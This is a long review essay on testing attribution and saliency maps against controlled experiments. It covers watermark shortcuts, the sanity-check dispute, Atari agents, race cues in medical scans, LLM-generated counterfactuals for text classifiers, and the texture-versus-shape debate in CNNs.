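The clean model gave the watermark the most importance of all, although it was trained without watermarks. The mark probably did disturb that model, which lost about 5 points of AUROC on the skewed test set. If so, its maps correctly showed that the mark affected the output, and would mislead only a viewer who took the highlight for a shortcut. Clark and colleagues go further and call the scores "largely independent of the actual model". Their own figures don't fully support this, since the clean model's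 maps differed noticeably from the others, and they concede that they cannot completely dismiss informativeness and novelty.

A more direct test would have compared, for each picture, how much the stamp changed a model's output with how much it changed the attribution map, because AUROC describes only a whole test set.

The networks were also small, with three convolutional layers, and an AUROC of about 0.9 is modest for telling cats from dogs. Clark and colleagues chose a standard design to keep their results comparable with earlier studies, including the one that found the tag on the horse pictures. Larger networks might produce more discriminating maps, but researchers would have to show this with the same comparison, because a map that highlights a real shortcut doesn't show that it would have left the same area unhighlighted if there were no shortcut.

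Defenders of attribution could also object that Clark and colleagues took absolute values and kept the software's default settings, including the zero baseline. Clark and colleagues reply that the defaults often follow the method developers' recommendations, and that tuning a method to find class-related features requires annotations of the correct features, which users typically do not have. The same objection to settings had come up eight years earlier.

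### The dispute over sanity checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that networks with random weights produced maps similar to those of trained networks. If that were generally true, the maps could explain very little of what a network had learned.

In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for Integrated Gradients to two choices in the analysis. The first was including black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of the handwritten digit images used in the study. With a black baseline, these pixels all score zero whatever the network does, and so many shared zeros push the rank correlation between two maps close to 1. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. It fell no further because the method multiplies by each pixel's brightness,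 which is the same in both maps. The second choice was taking absolute values. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero, even with the black pixels included. They added that this did not show the maps to be trustworthy.

The expanded study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), took up these concerns and reported results with and without the signs of the attributions. It proposed two tests. One replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. The other trains a network on shuffled labels, so that it has to memorise arbitrary answers, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. A map that changes little in either test cannot explain what the network learned.

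Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The signs of its attributions changed as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird remained visible. Sundararajan and Taly were right about the signs, but people usually look at maps instead of calculating correlations, so the visible outline remained a practical problem.

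Later replies questioned the tests themselves. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that when a picture contains only one centred object, a random network and a trained one may both respond to that object, and then even a good method would give similar maps. They built pictures from two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both halves for a random one. Guided backpropagation now passed the test, but so did the plain gradient, so they suspected that the test is too weak to show which method is better.

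Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that noisy methods have an unfair advantage. Researchers often compare two maps, $A$ and $B$, with a similarity index that contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so the index reports that the map has changed almost completely. A method that draws random dots would pass with top marks.

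Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network unchanged. Suppose the network is $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ keeps its weights and $g$ is randomised. If a pixel has no effect on $\phi(x)$, it has no effect on the network's output, whatever weights $g$ has. A faithful map should give that pixel no relevance both before and after randomisation. In occlusion tests, guided backpropagation and LRP did much better than the gradient methods that had passed the sanity checks. The group includes several of LRP's inventors, who had an interest in the outcome, but the argument about noise rests on arithmetic.

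Most of these replies do not apply to the watermark study. Clark and colleagues compared only fully trained networks, so the comparison did not depend on random weights, and a noisy map would not have concentrated on the watermark. The objection about signs and baselines still applies and could explain why the maps looked alike, but a developer using default software would get the same maps.

### Shortcuts that the user does not know about

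A more serious limitation of the comparison is that Clark and colleagues knew which cue to vary. The test that exposed the skewed model needed pictures in which the watermark was no longer associated with dogs, and nobody would collect such pictures without suspecting the watermark. Attribution maps should be most valuable when nobody yet suspects a cue.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted one of three artefacts in a single class of training pictures: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The pictures were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To test whether a model relied on the artefact, they added it to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the model switched to the class with the artefact. They called a model "spurious"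 if it switched more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time.

They then compared maps from both kinds of model, using the same similarity index that Binder and colleagues criticised, on which 1 means identical. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the spurious model's maps resembled an ideal map of the tag, with similarities of 0.65 to 0.81 depending on the method. But the normal model's maps also resembled it, at 0.46 to 0.61, although that model ignored the tag. For the dog photographs, the ranges were almost the same, at 0.71 to 0.88 for the spurious model and 0.73 to 0.81 for the normal one. Clark and colleagues later found the same kind of false alarm with watermarks. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

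Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps on ordinary pictures, to represent a user who has no pictures with the artefact. They concluded that the maps would not alert anyone to the tag or the stripes. On the hand X-rays, however, the similarity for three of the four methods was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale. The maps did differ, but the difference did not point to the tag, which wasn't in the pictures. It is also hard to know how much of the difference came from the shortcut, because the maps of two normal models with different starting weights might have differed as well.

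In a user study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For the spurious model, people who saw no explanation gave a median rating of 4, and people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave 3. The maps made people hesitate but not reject the model, and telling them about possible artefacts left the median at 3. The median was as low as 2 only in the group that knew about possible artefacts and saw scores for named concepts, one of which was the artefact itself.

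Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable conclusion by using a classifier instead of human viewers. They trained 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without, on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained the classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind and tested whether it could tell, from a single map, if one of the remaining 60 models relied on the shortcut. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

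With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was 72% to 83% accurate on one set of shapes and at least 98% accurate on the other. On the second set, it was nearly as accurate with pictures that lacked the artefact and belonged to classes the shortcut did not involve. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could have used. They also showed that the earlier similarity measures can mislead, since maps of pure noise scored almost the same as ideal maps. The new classifier was 51% accurate with noise and 82% accurate with ideal maps.

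The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because a map can contain a trace of a shortcut that a person wouldn't see. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a map would alert a person to the shortcut, while Cardozo and colleagues tested whether the map contains any trace of it. The classifier was also trained on something no developer has, a set of 140 models already labelled as having the shortcut or not, all involving the same artefact and the same kind of picture. Anyone able to build 70 models with a given shortcut already knows what the shortcut is, so "unknown" refers to whether a new model uses the shortcut, not to the shortcut itself.

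The classifier may instead have learned to recognise models trained on data containing the artefact, whether or not they relied on it, because the models without the shortcut were trained on a clean dataset. In the watermark study, the clean model's maps stood out, while the maps of the skewed and balanced models were hard to tell apart. Including balanced models would have shown which difference the classifier was using.

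Delzer and Bender's 2026 reproducibility study used a shortcut much like the watermark. They trained a classifier to recognise smiling faces and stamped every face with a mark that was usually bolder on the smiling ones. The signed LRP maps showed a bold mark as evidence for a smile and, on at least one unsmiling face, as evidence against the correct answer. This is more informative than a map of absolute values. But Delzer and Bender had no balanced model for comparison, and the two-pixel example shows that a sign can depend on how the software encodes brightness.

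Their most successful correction method uses an image generator to make small, realistic changes that flip the classifier's answer, which suggests a way to run experiments without naming the cue first. For one unsmiling face, the method left the mouth unchanged and made the watermark bolder, and the classifier switched to "smiling". A viewer only has to know what a smile looks like to see that something is wrong. The method still depends on the generator finding a change that people can recognise, and Delzer and Bender measured how well it repaired classifiers, not how often it revealed shortcuts people had not suspected.

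## Using saliency maps to propose hypotheses and experiments to test them

A saliency map can lead researchers to a cue they would never have thought to test, but it can also highlight a cue that the model ignores. Researchers can therefore use the map to form a hypothesis and then test it with an experiment. Atrey and colleagues argue for this approach in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* and test it on agents that play Atari games.

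### Turning a map into a claim that can fail

Atrey and colleagues first surveyed how other researchers used saliency maps. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used the maps as evidence about how an agent behaves, making 46 such claims in total. In all 46, the researchers treated the highlighted area as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims had further experimental support.

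Those three tests were simple. In one, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising routes, so they placed an extra pellet beside a route from its training. The agent kept to its route and did not eat the pellet. The same researchers noticed that their Space Invaders agent preferred to shoot from the left edge. When they inverted the triangular formation of enemy ships, the agent repeated its old strategy and failed to clear them. In the third, visualisations for the submarine game Seaquest suggested that the agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. The researchers then watched it play and found that it died mostly of suffocation, not collisions.

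Other claims were so vague that no result could have counted against them. One paper said that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues ask how anyone could show that it hadn't. Another said that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its goal. To avoid this, they recommend writing every claim in the same form:

$$\{\text{concepts } X\} \text{ are salient} \implies \text{the agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\} \text{, resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

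A popular claim about Breakout is that agents learn to aim at tunnels, the gaps they open in the wall of bricks. In the recommended form, the hypothesis is that the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. Stating the hypothesis before the test partly addresses Taylor and Taylor's complaint that explainable AI lacks hypotheses stated in advance, although the hypothesis is still formed after seeing the saliency map.

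Atrey and colleagues ran the tests in ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that let them set the state of the game directly. They reasoned that a trained network's representations stay the same from one frame to the next, so if the network has learned to recognise tunnels, its maps should highlight a tunnel wherever it appears. They measured the average saliency in a box around each object for three kinds of map, based on gradients, on blurring small regions and on masking whole objects.

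### Three tests on game-playing agents

In Breakout, the tunnel became less salient when Atrey and colleagues slid the wall to the left and more salient when they slid it to the right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. They conclude that location was a confound, because the tunnel's salience depended heavily on its position on the screen.

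This is good evidence against reading the map as a tunnel detector, but weaker evidence on whether the agent aims at tunnels, because nobody counted where the ball went. The agent may have learned something about one part of the screen rather than about tunnels. Or it may recognise tunnels everywhere, and the map may not reliably show what it recognises. Counting how often the ball enters the tunnel at each position would help distinguish these explanations.

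The second test did measure what the agent achieved. In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route, because the score indicates how far along the agent is in a game that always unfolds the same way. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and followed 50 runs of each change for up to 1,000 time steps. The table shows how closely changes in reward tracked changes in the saliency of the score, for maps made by masking objects.

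| Change to the displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Replaced by a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.041 |
| Started at 3,000 and counted down | 0.119 |

Changes to the score reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, and scores that changed erratically clearly hurt the agent. The saliency of the score stayed close to its usual pattern throughout, so someone who saw only the maps could not have told which changes would do harm.

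The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but its results table lists only the one for the fixed score as insignificant. The correlations are weak either way, because even 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Some of the correlation may arise because the researchers set an agent's saliency to zero and froze its reward when it died early, which ties the two measures together.

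The saliency maps failed as a guide to behaviour, as Atrey and colleagues conclude, but they worked well as a source of hypotheses. Few people would expect an agent to need the score display, but the maps highlighted it, and changing it affected how well the agent played.

Enemies close to the player seemed to be more salient, so the third hypothesis was that the agent identifies nearby enemies and therefore avoids them. Atrey and colleagues measured how saliency varied with distance in 1,000 frames of ordinary play, and then in an experiment where they moved the enemies closer and farther away. In the object-masking maps, distance had no consistent relation to saliency in ordinary play and almost no effect on it in the experiment.

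The paper reports the result for the blurring maps only in its appendix. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one was still statistically significant. The pattern in ordinary play therefore probably came largely from something that changed along with distance. But like the Breakout test, this one measured only whether the map behaved as expected, not whether the agent avoided enemies.

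### When the experiment agrees with the map

Experiments sometimes support the saliency map. The developers of PilotNet, a network that steers a car from camera images, tested their saliency maps by shifting parts of the image sideways. Moving the salient pixels changed the steering, while moving all the other pixels hardly did. Unlike the Breakout test, this one measured the network's output directly. It confirmed that the map had found the pixels that mattered, but it could not show which of their properties the network used.

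In a medical example, researchers went beyond locating the information and considered what it might be. Programs that outline the heart in MRI scans can be less accurate for Black patients than for White patients, or the reverse, depending on who was in the training data. To find out why, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, trained a separate network to tell from a single image whether a person was Black or White. They used scans of 218 people from each group, matched for age and sex, and the network was right 95.9% of the time. When they gave it only the experts' outlines of the heart, accuracy fell to 74.2%, so most of the difference lay in the images themselves.

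They then made Grad-CAM maps for the test images and sorted them by eye. The strongest highlight fell on the heart in only 6% of the images. It fell on other parts of the body, such as the fat under the skin, in 42%, and on image artefacts in 50%. This suggests that the network should do badly if it sees only the heart and well if it sees everything else, a hypothesis that could easily have failed. Cropping the images tightly around the heart lowered accuracy to 55.4%, close to guessing, while blurring out the heart lowered it only to 91.3%.

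Lee and colleagues trained new networks on the altered images, so these figures show where the information is but don't directly show what the first network used. Still, if a network trained on images cropped to the heart can barely beat guessing, the first network probably did not reach 95.9% by relying on the heart. The blurred result is less informative, because a network trained without a visible heart may learn to use cues that the first network did not.

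The maps left two possible explanations outside the heart, body fat and artefacts. The Black participants had a higher average body mass index (BMI), so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with people matched for BMI as well as age. Accuracy fell to 55.4%. This points strongly to body fat, although accuracy was exactly the same for cropped images, which may be a coincidence or a mistake. The White participants had by chance been scanned earlier on average, a possible source of artefacts, so the researchers also matched people by scan year. This did not change the bias in the outlining programs.

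That bias was the original problem, and the experiments solved only part of it. Training the outlining programs on cropped images reduced the accuracy gap between Black and White patients but did not close it, and the gap also remained after matching for BMI. The features that let one network recognise race therefore do not fully explain why another outlines some hearts less accurately. The map and the experiments agreed, but they were about a race-recognition network used as a stand-in for the outlining programs that Lee and colleagues wanted to explain.

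### When no single cue explains the result

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99, even on datasets from other hospitals, although radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from a scan. The researchers then tried to find out how the networks did it.

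They first tested how well individual characteristics that differ on average between racial groups predicted race without the image. BMI alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. Breast density gave 0.54 on mammograms, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61 on chest X-rays. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. When they clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays to remove information about bone density, the AUROC for Black patients was still about 0.95.

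These results rule out simple versions of each explanation, because a network cannot get an AUROC of 0.97 from a cue that supports only 0.55. They do not rule out related cues. BMI does not record where fat lies, for example, and an X-ray may contain more information about body shape than BMI does. Disease may also play some part, since a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, though balancing the data may have left it fewer images to learn from.

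Gichoya and colleagues also filtered the coarse structure out of the images until the radiologists on the team could no longer tell they were looking at an X-ray, but the networks still did well. Covering the regions that saliency maps highlighted lowered the AUROC, but never below 0.67. Removing any one square of a three-by-three grid made little difference, and in most cases a network given only one of the nine squares did almost as well as one given the whole image. The researchers could not isolate any feature or region that accounted for the networks' performance.

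One reason for this could be that the same information appears in many places. Suppose a model's output is the larger of two features:

$$f = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

When both features are 1, the output is 1. Removing either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone leaves it at 1, so an experimenter who removes one feature at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing both lowers the output to 0. Occlusion maps have the same weakness because they also cover one part at a time.

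Unlike the heart network, Gichoya and colleagues' networks still recognised race among patients with similar BMI, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. The two studies used different kinds of scan, and Lee and colleagues had 436 people, while the chest X-ray datasets had tens of thousands. A network can learn fainter cues from more examples, so matching for BMI might have removed the only cue that the heart network had enough data to learn.

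### Finding cues that nobody suspects

In all these cases, a person had to suggest what to test, either from a map or from medical knowledge. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this step for text classifiers. Its main example is a task in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Ravuru and Srivastava tested RoBERTa and BERT, another small, older language model, because earlier researchers had documented the shortcuts that both use on this task.

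GPT-4o, a language model, first reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns that might predict the label. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. For example, one pattern is true if the second sentence contains a word like "never" or "not". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each line of code matches the description of its pattern. GPT-4o produced 625 candidates from 5,000 examples, and 172 remained after faulty code and duplicates were removed.

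The program then runs each pattern on the data to see whether it goes with a particular label. It uses the odds ratio, which compares the odds of label $y$ when pattern $b$ is present with the odds when it is absent:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(y \mid b)\,/\,P(\text{not } y \mid b)}{P(y \mid \text{not } b)\,/\,P(\text{not } y \mid \text{not } b)}$$

With hundreds of candidates, some will match a label by chance. The program therefore corrects for the number of tests and repeats each successful test on held-out examples. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten best patterns.

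So far, nothing has involved the classifier, which may ignore a pattern even if it is common in the data. The next step is a quick check on examples where the pattern points to the wrong answer, to see whether the classifier gives that answer unusually often. All ten patterns passed for both models. The program then runs a controlled experiment. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, the code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B works out the answer to the new version without being told the old one. The effect for one example is the change in the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label:

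$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{rewritten}}) - p(y \mid x)$$

Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as a shortcut if the average probability falls by more than three percentage points and the fall is statistically significant. By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The table shows the average change for BERT on five of these patterns.

| Pattern | Associated answer | Odds ratio | Change (points) | Which models use it |
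|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| The second sentence has a negative word | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

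The difference between the two models is a good argument for experiments, since both learned from the same data and the odds ratios alone could not have shown it. The last row is less convincing. Ravuru and Srivastava present it as a strong pattern that neither model exploits, but BERT's average change of −7.4 points is about as large as the change for some patterns that passed. This pattern had only 27 usable rewrites, and they calculated that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw, so it would be safer to call the result undecided.

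The confirmed patterns also helped repair classifiers. Retraining BERT to account for them raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on a test set designed to catch models that rely on shared words. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, UNMASK showed that mentions of religious, racial and other groups made classifiers more likely to label a comment toxic. Retraining BERT's last layer raised its accuracy on the group where it did worst from 59.0% to 71.8%, about as high as with an earlier method that needed hand-labelled groups.

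UNMASK does not use feature attribution. A language model proposes its hypotheses by reading the data, whereas a saliency map is computed from the model under study. This answers the argument that researchers need attribution to know what to test. But Ravuru and Srivastava compared their hypotheses with statistics on single words, not with hypotheses drawn from attribution scores. For the toxic comments, the single-word statistics produced ten insults and none of the group names.

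It is also uncertain how well the method finds unknown cues. Researchers had been writing about shared words and negation in this task since 2018, and GPT-4o's training data may have included discussion of both. UNMASK can only find patterns that fit in a line of code, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or style. It also works only on text, so it could not have found the copyright tag on the horse pictures.

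### What generated counterfactuals cost and get wrong

Ye and colleagues edited only 50 questions for their study of question answering, which suggests that rewriting examples by hand is slow. A full run of UNMASK on the sentence task, using language models instead, cost $9.54, including $6.89 for the rewrites and $0.23 for checking them. The same rewrites were used to test every model.

A person audited 100 of the rewrites that had passed the automatic checks. The pattern was gone in 98, and the correct answer was unchanged in 94. For the sentence task, the answer was unchanged in 45 of 50. The other five were borderline, such as one that changed "never" to "rarely" and turned a contradiction into something weaker.

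Even a few such errors matter when the effects are small. If the right answer changes, a perfect classifier should change its answer too. In the worst case, it would move by 100 points on a tenth of the rewrites and by nothing on the rest, for an average change of

$$0.1 \times (-100) + 0.9 \times 0 = -10 \text{ points}$$

This is as large as many of the effects in the table, although the classifier in this example uses no shortcut. The real distortion is probably much smaller, because the errors were subtle. RoBERTa's changes on the same rewrites were also less than three points for three of the patterns that BERT used. On film reviews, where the patterns were words like "terrible", BERT's average change was under one point.

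Errors can also hide a shortcut. In one of the paper's examples, the original sentence says "neither" Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form because "no one knows" the style. The rewrite says they "cannot" use it because the style is "unknown". The rewrite passes the code's check because "cannot" is missing from the list of negative words. A classifier that relies on negation could still respond to "cannot", in which case the test would understate that reliance.

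The same rewrite removed four patterns at once, which pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. If several patterns occur in one example, the program removes them together, and the whole change counts towards each pattern's estimate. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their figures are therefore upper bounds on what each pattern contributes. When they removed patterns one at a time from the toxic comments, nine of the ten still affected BERT.

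Other ways of making counterfactual inputs have their own costs and errors:

| Method | What it requires | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the state of a game | A program that draws the input from a known state | The change also affects something else, such as an escape route |
| Covering, blurring or shifting pixels | Only the image and the model | The model has never seen such images and may react to their strangeness |
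| Retraining on altered images | The training data and several new training runs | The results describe the new models, not the original one |
| Rewriting with a language model | A few dollars and a way to check the rewrites | The right answer changes, or other properties change along with the cue |

Image generators, which sometimes rebuild the object they were meant to remove, belong somewhere between the second and last rows. Confirming that every trace of an object is gone from a picture is harder than confirming that a word is gone from a sentence, which code can do.

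### Keeping a record of what the tests found

Each of these experiments answers one question about one model, and its results usually end up in a separate paper or report. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* proposes to collect them in a single record that stays with the model for as long as it is in use. The record has five parts: a store of observations, a choice of what form the theory may take, a procedure for building and revising the theory, the current theory, and documentation that lets outsiders check the whole record. The theory must reproduce the model's output for every observation in the store. If a new observation contradicts the theory, the procedure must revise it until it matches every observation again.

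The paper demonstrates this on a small network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three age classes from seven measurements. The theory consists of rules about ranges, such as one that assigns an age class to every animal whose length and weight lie within certain limits. For each animal, LIME picks up to three measurements that count most in favour of the network's answer, and the rule may use only those. When an animal falls outside every range, the program stretches a range to include it or creates a new one. When an animal falls inside a range with the wrong label, the program breaks up that range and reassigns the animals in it.

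After 4,177 animals and 187 revisions, the theory had 20 ranges. About 95% of the animals therefore fitted it without a revision. This is some evidence that the rules capture a real regularity, but they cannot predict the network's answers on their own, because the program first has to run LIME on the network to find out which rule applies to a new animal.

Unusually, the program stores attribution scores as observations instead of treating them as explanations. Many theories can reproduce the same answers, and the scores narrow the choice among them. The scores can also fail a test: if two animals have identical values on the measurements LIME selected but the network labels them differently, those measurements cannot be all that matters. The program then allows more measurements per rule and starts again. If that doesn't help, the maintainers have to consider whether the attribution method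 is at fault.

Fitting every past observation is a weaker standard for a theory than correctly predicting the result of an experiment, since a plain list of all the inputs and answers would fit them perfectly. The abalone record contains only unaltered animals, although LIME ran the network on 5,000 altered versions of each one to compute its scores. The program kept the scores but discarded the altered versions, which were the closest thing to experiments in the procedure. Within the same framework, a researcher could store altered inputs with the network's answers, so that the theory has to account for them too.

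The proposal assumes that the model never changes. If its owner retrains it, the old answers no longer count as observations, and the theory has to be rebuilt. The owner can still run the stored inputs through the new version to see which answers have changed.

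## The dispute over texture and shape in image classifiers

Researchers still disagree about what the best-known experiment on image classifiers measured. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) asked whether networks recognise an object by its shape or by its texture, meaning a surface pattern, such as fur, that looks much the same all over. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, apply the same small filters at every position in a picture and were the standard image classifiers at the time.

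Many researchers believed that these networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects. Ritter and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on shape than on colour fitted that view, but other results did not. For example, networks could still classify pictures with scrambled shapes but did badly on sketches, which have outlines and no texture.

A saliency map could not have shown whether a classifier relied on texture or shape, because a cat's fur and the outline of its head occupy the same part of the picture. Geirhos and colleagues list visualisations that highlight object parts among the evidence for the shape view, but a network that relied on the fur on a cat's face could produce similar highlights.

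### A cat with elephant skin

The simplest experiment removes one cue. When Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on black silhouettes or edge drawings, the networks did much worse than people. But the networks had been trained on photographs, without any such images, so the unfamiliar style was a confound.

They therefore made pictures in which shape and texture pointed to different answers. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The researchers started with 160 objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, in 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. For things without a distinctive surface, the texture was a crowd of the same object, such as many bottles side by side. All four networks in the study had classified all these source pictures correctly. Combining the sources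 gave 1,280 cue-conflict pictures.

Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The score, called shape bias, is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ and $n_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that match the picture's shape and its texture.

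| | Shape (%) | Texture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

People almost always labelled the cat with elephant skin "cat", while the networks tended to label it "elephant". In a control experiment, another ten people were told to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias.

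The score leaves out the many answers that match neither shape nor texture. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial share of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. In a later study using the same kind of picture, ResNet-50 named the shape for 11.7% of the pictures and the texture for 48.4%, so the score left out about 40% of its answers.

### Changing the training data

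A network may be able to classify ImageNet photographs by texture alone, in which case training on them would do little to make it learn shapes. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserved the object's outline but made its texture useless for identifying it.

The researchers checked the repainted pictures with networks that can use only small patches of an image. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10% of repainted ones. A full ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures reached 79% on them by the same measure. Its shape bias on the cue-conflict pictures was 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. It also handled almost every kind of image distortion except blur better than the ordinarily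 trained network did.

The retrained network behaved as Geirhos and colleagues' explanation predicted. Both networks had the same architecture, so the training data must have caused most of the preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues applied style transfer to both the training and the test pictures, which could have helped the retrained network, but they used a different technique for each set to reduce that risk.

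In a follow-up, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) changed the networks' preference for texture over shape without using paintings. They first tested whether shape is harder than texture for these networks to learn. They trained networks on large letters built from small copies of another letter, with either the large letter or the small one as the right answer. The networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

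The cause therefore seemed to be ordinary ImageNet training, which usually uses random crops, some covering as little as 8% of the photograph. A crop that small may show plenty of fur but no outline. Using crops from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. In another series of experiments, Hermann and colleagues kept random crops but made them larger, distorted the colours, added blur and noise, and trained for longer. Shape bias reached 62.2%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Changing the architecture had much less effect. Shape bias was 23.2% for the original ResNet-50 and 20.2% for a version that replaced convolutions with attention, which lets the network weigh nearby positions by their content.

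Networks that classified images by texture still carried information about shape. When Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity in AlexNet's convolutional layers, it identified a cue-conflict picture's shape 77.9% of the time and its texture 65.6% of the time. Much of the shape information disappeared in the later layers that produce the network's answer.

### What came along with the texture

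In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out three confounds in the cue-conflict test.

One objection is that the textures carried other cues. A "chair" texture made from many chairs contains legs, backs and typical colours, so a network that answers "chair" may be recognising small shapes. Geirhos and colleagues had noted that such a texture includes local shapes, but still counted the answer as based on texture.

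The texture also filled the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appeared only once. A convolutional network adds up evidence from all positions, so the texture had far more chances to influence the answer.

The third problem is that the icons the human participants clicked on showed the outlines of objects, which may have steered them towards shape when they were unsure. This is plausible but untested, since Burgert and colleagues did not repeat the cue-conflict test with written names. The control experiment with texture instructions doesn't rule it out, because it used the same icons.

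The background problem has the best evidence, and Tartaglini, Vong and Lake had found it three years earlier in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022). They gradually faded the backgrounds of the original cue-conflict pictures to white. They used Ritter and colleagues' three-picture test, but replaced the colour match with a texture match. With the background intact, ResNet-50 chose shape 2% of the time. As the background faded, every network they tested chose shape more often. ResNet-50 ended with a slight preference for shape, and several other networks chose it 70% to 80% of the time.

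Part of this effect may have had little to do with recognising objects. An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights also strongly preferred shape, possibly because pictures with the same shape overlapped pixel by pixel. To test this, Tartaglini and colleagues moved the shapes to random places, and all the networks still chose shape more than half the time. They also repeated the fading test with the original scoring method and found a very similar pattern.

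The appendix to the 2018 paper already contained a hint of this. In one control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut each texture to fit inside a silhouette on a white background, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker. The researchers considered these pictures harder to interpret and said the results largely agreed with the main ones.

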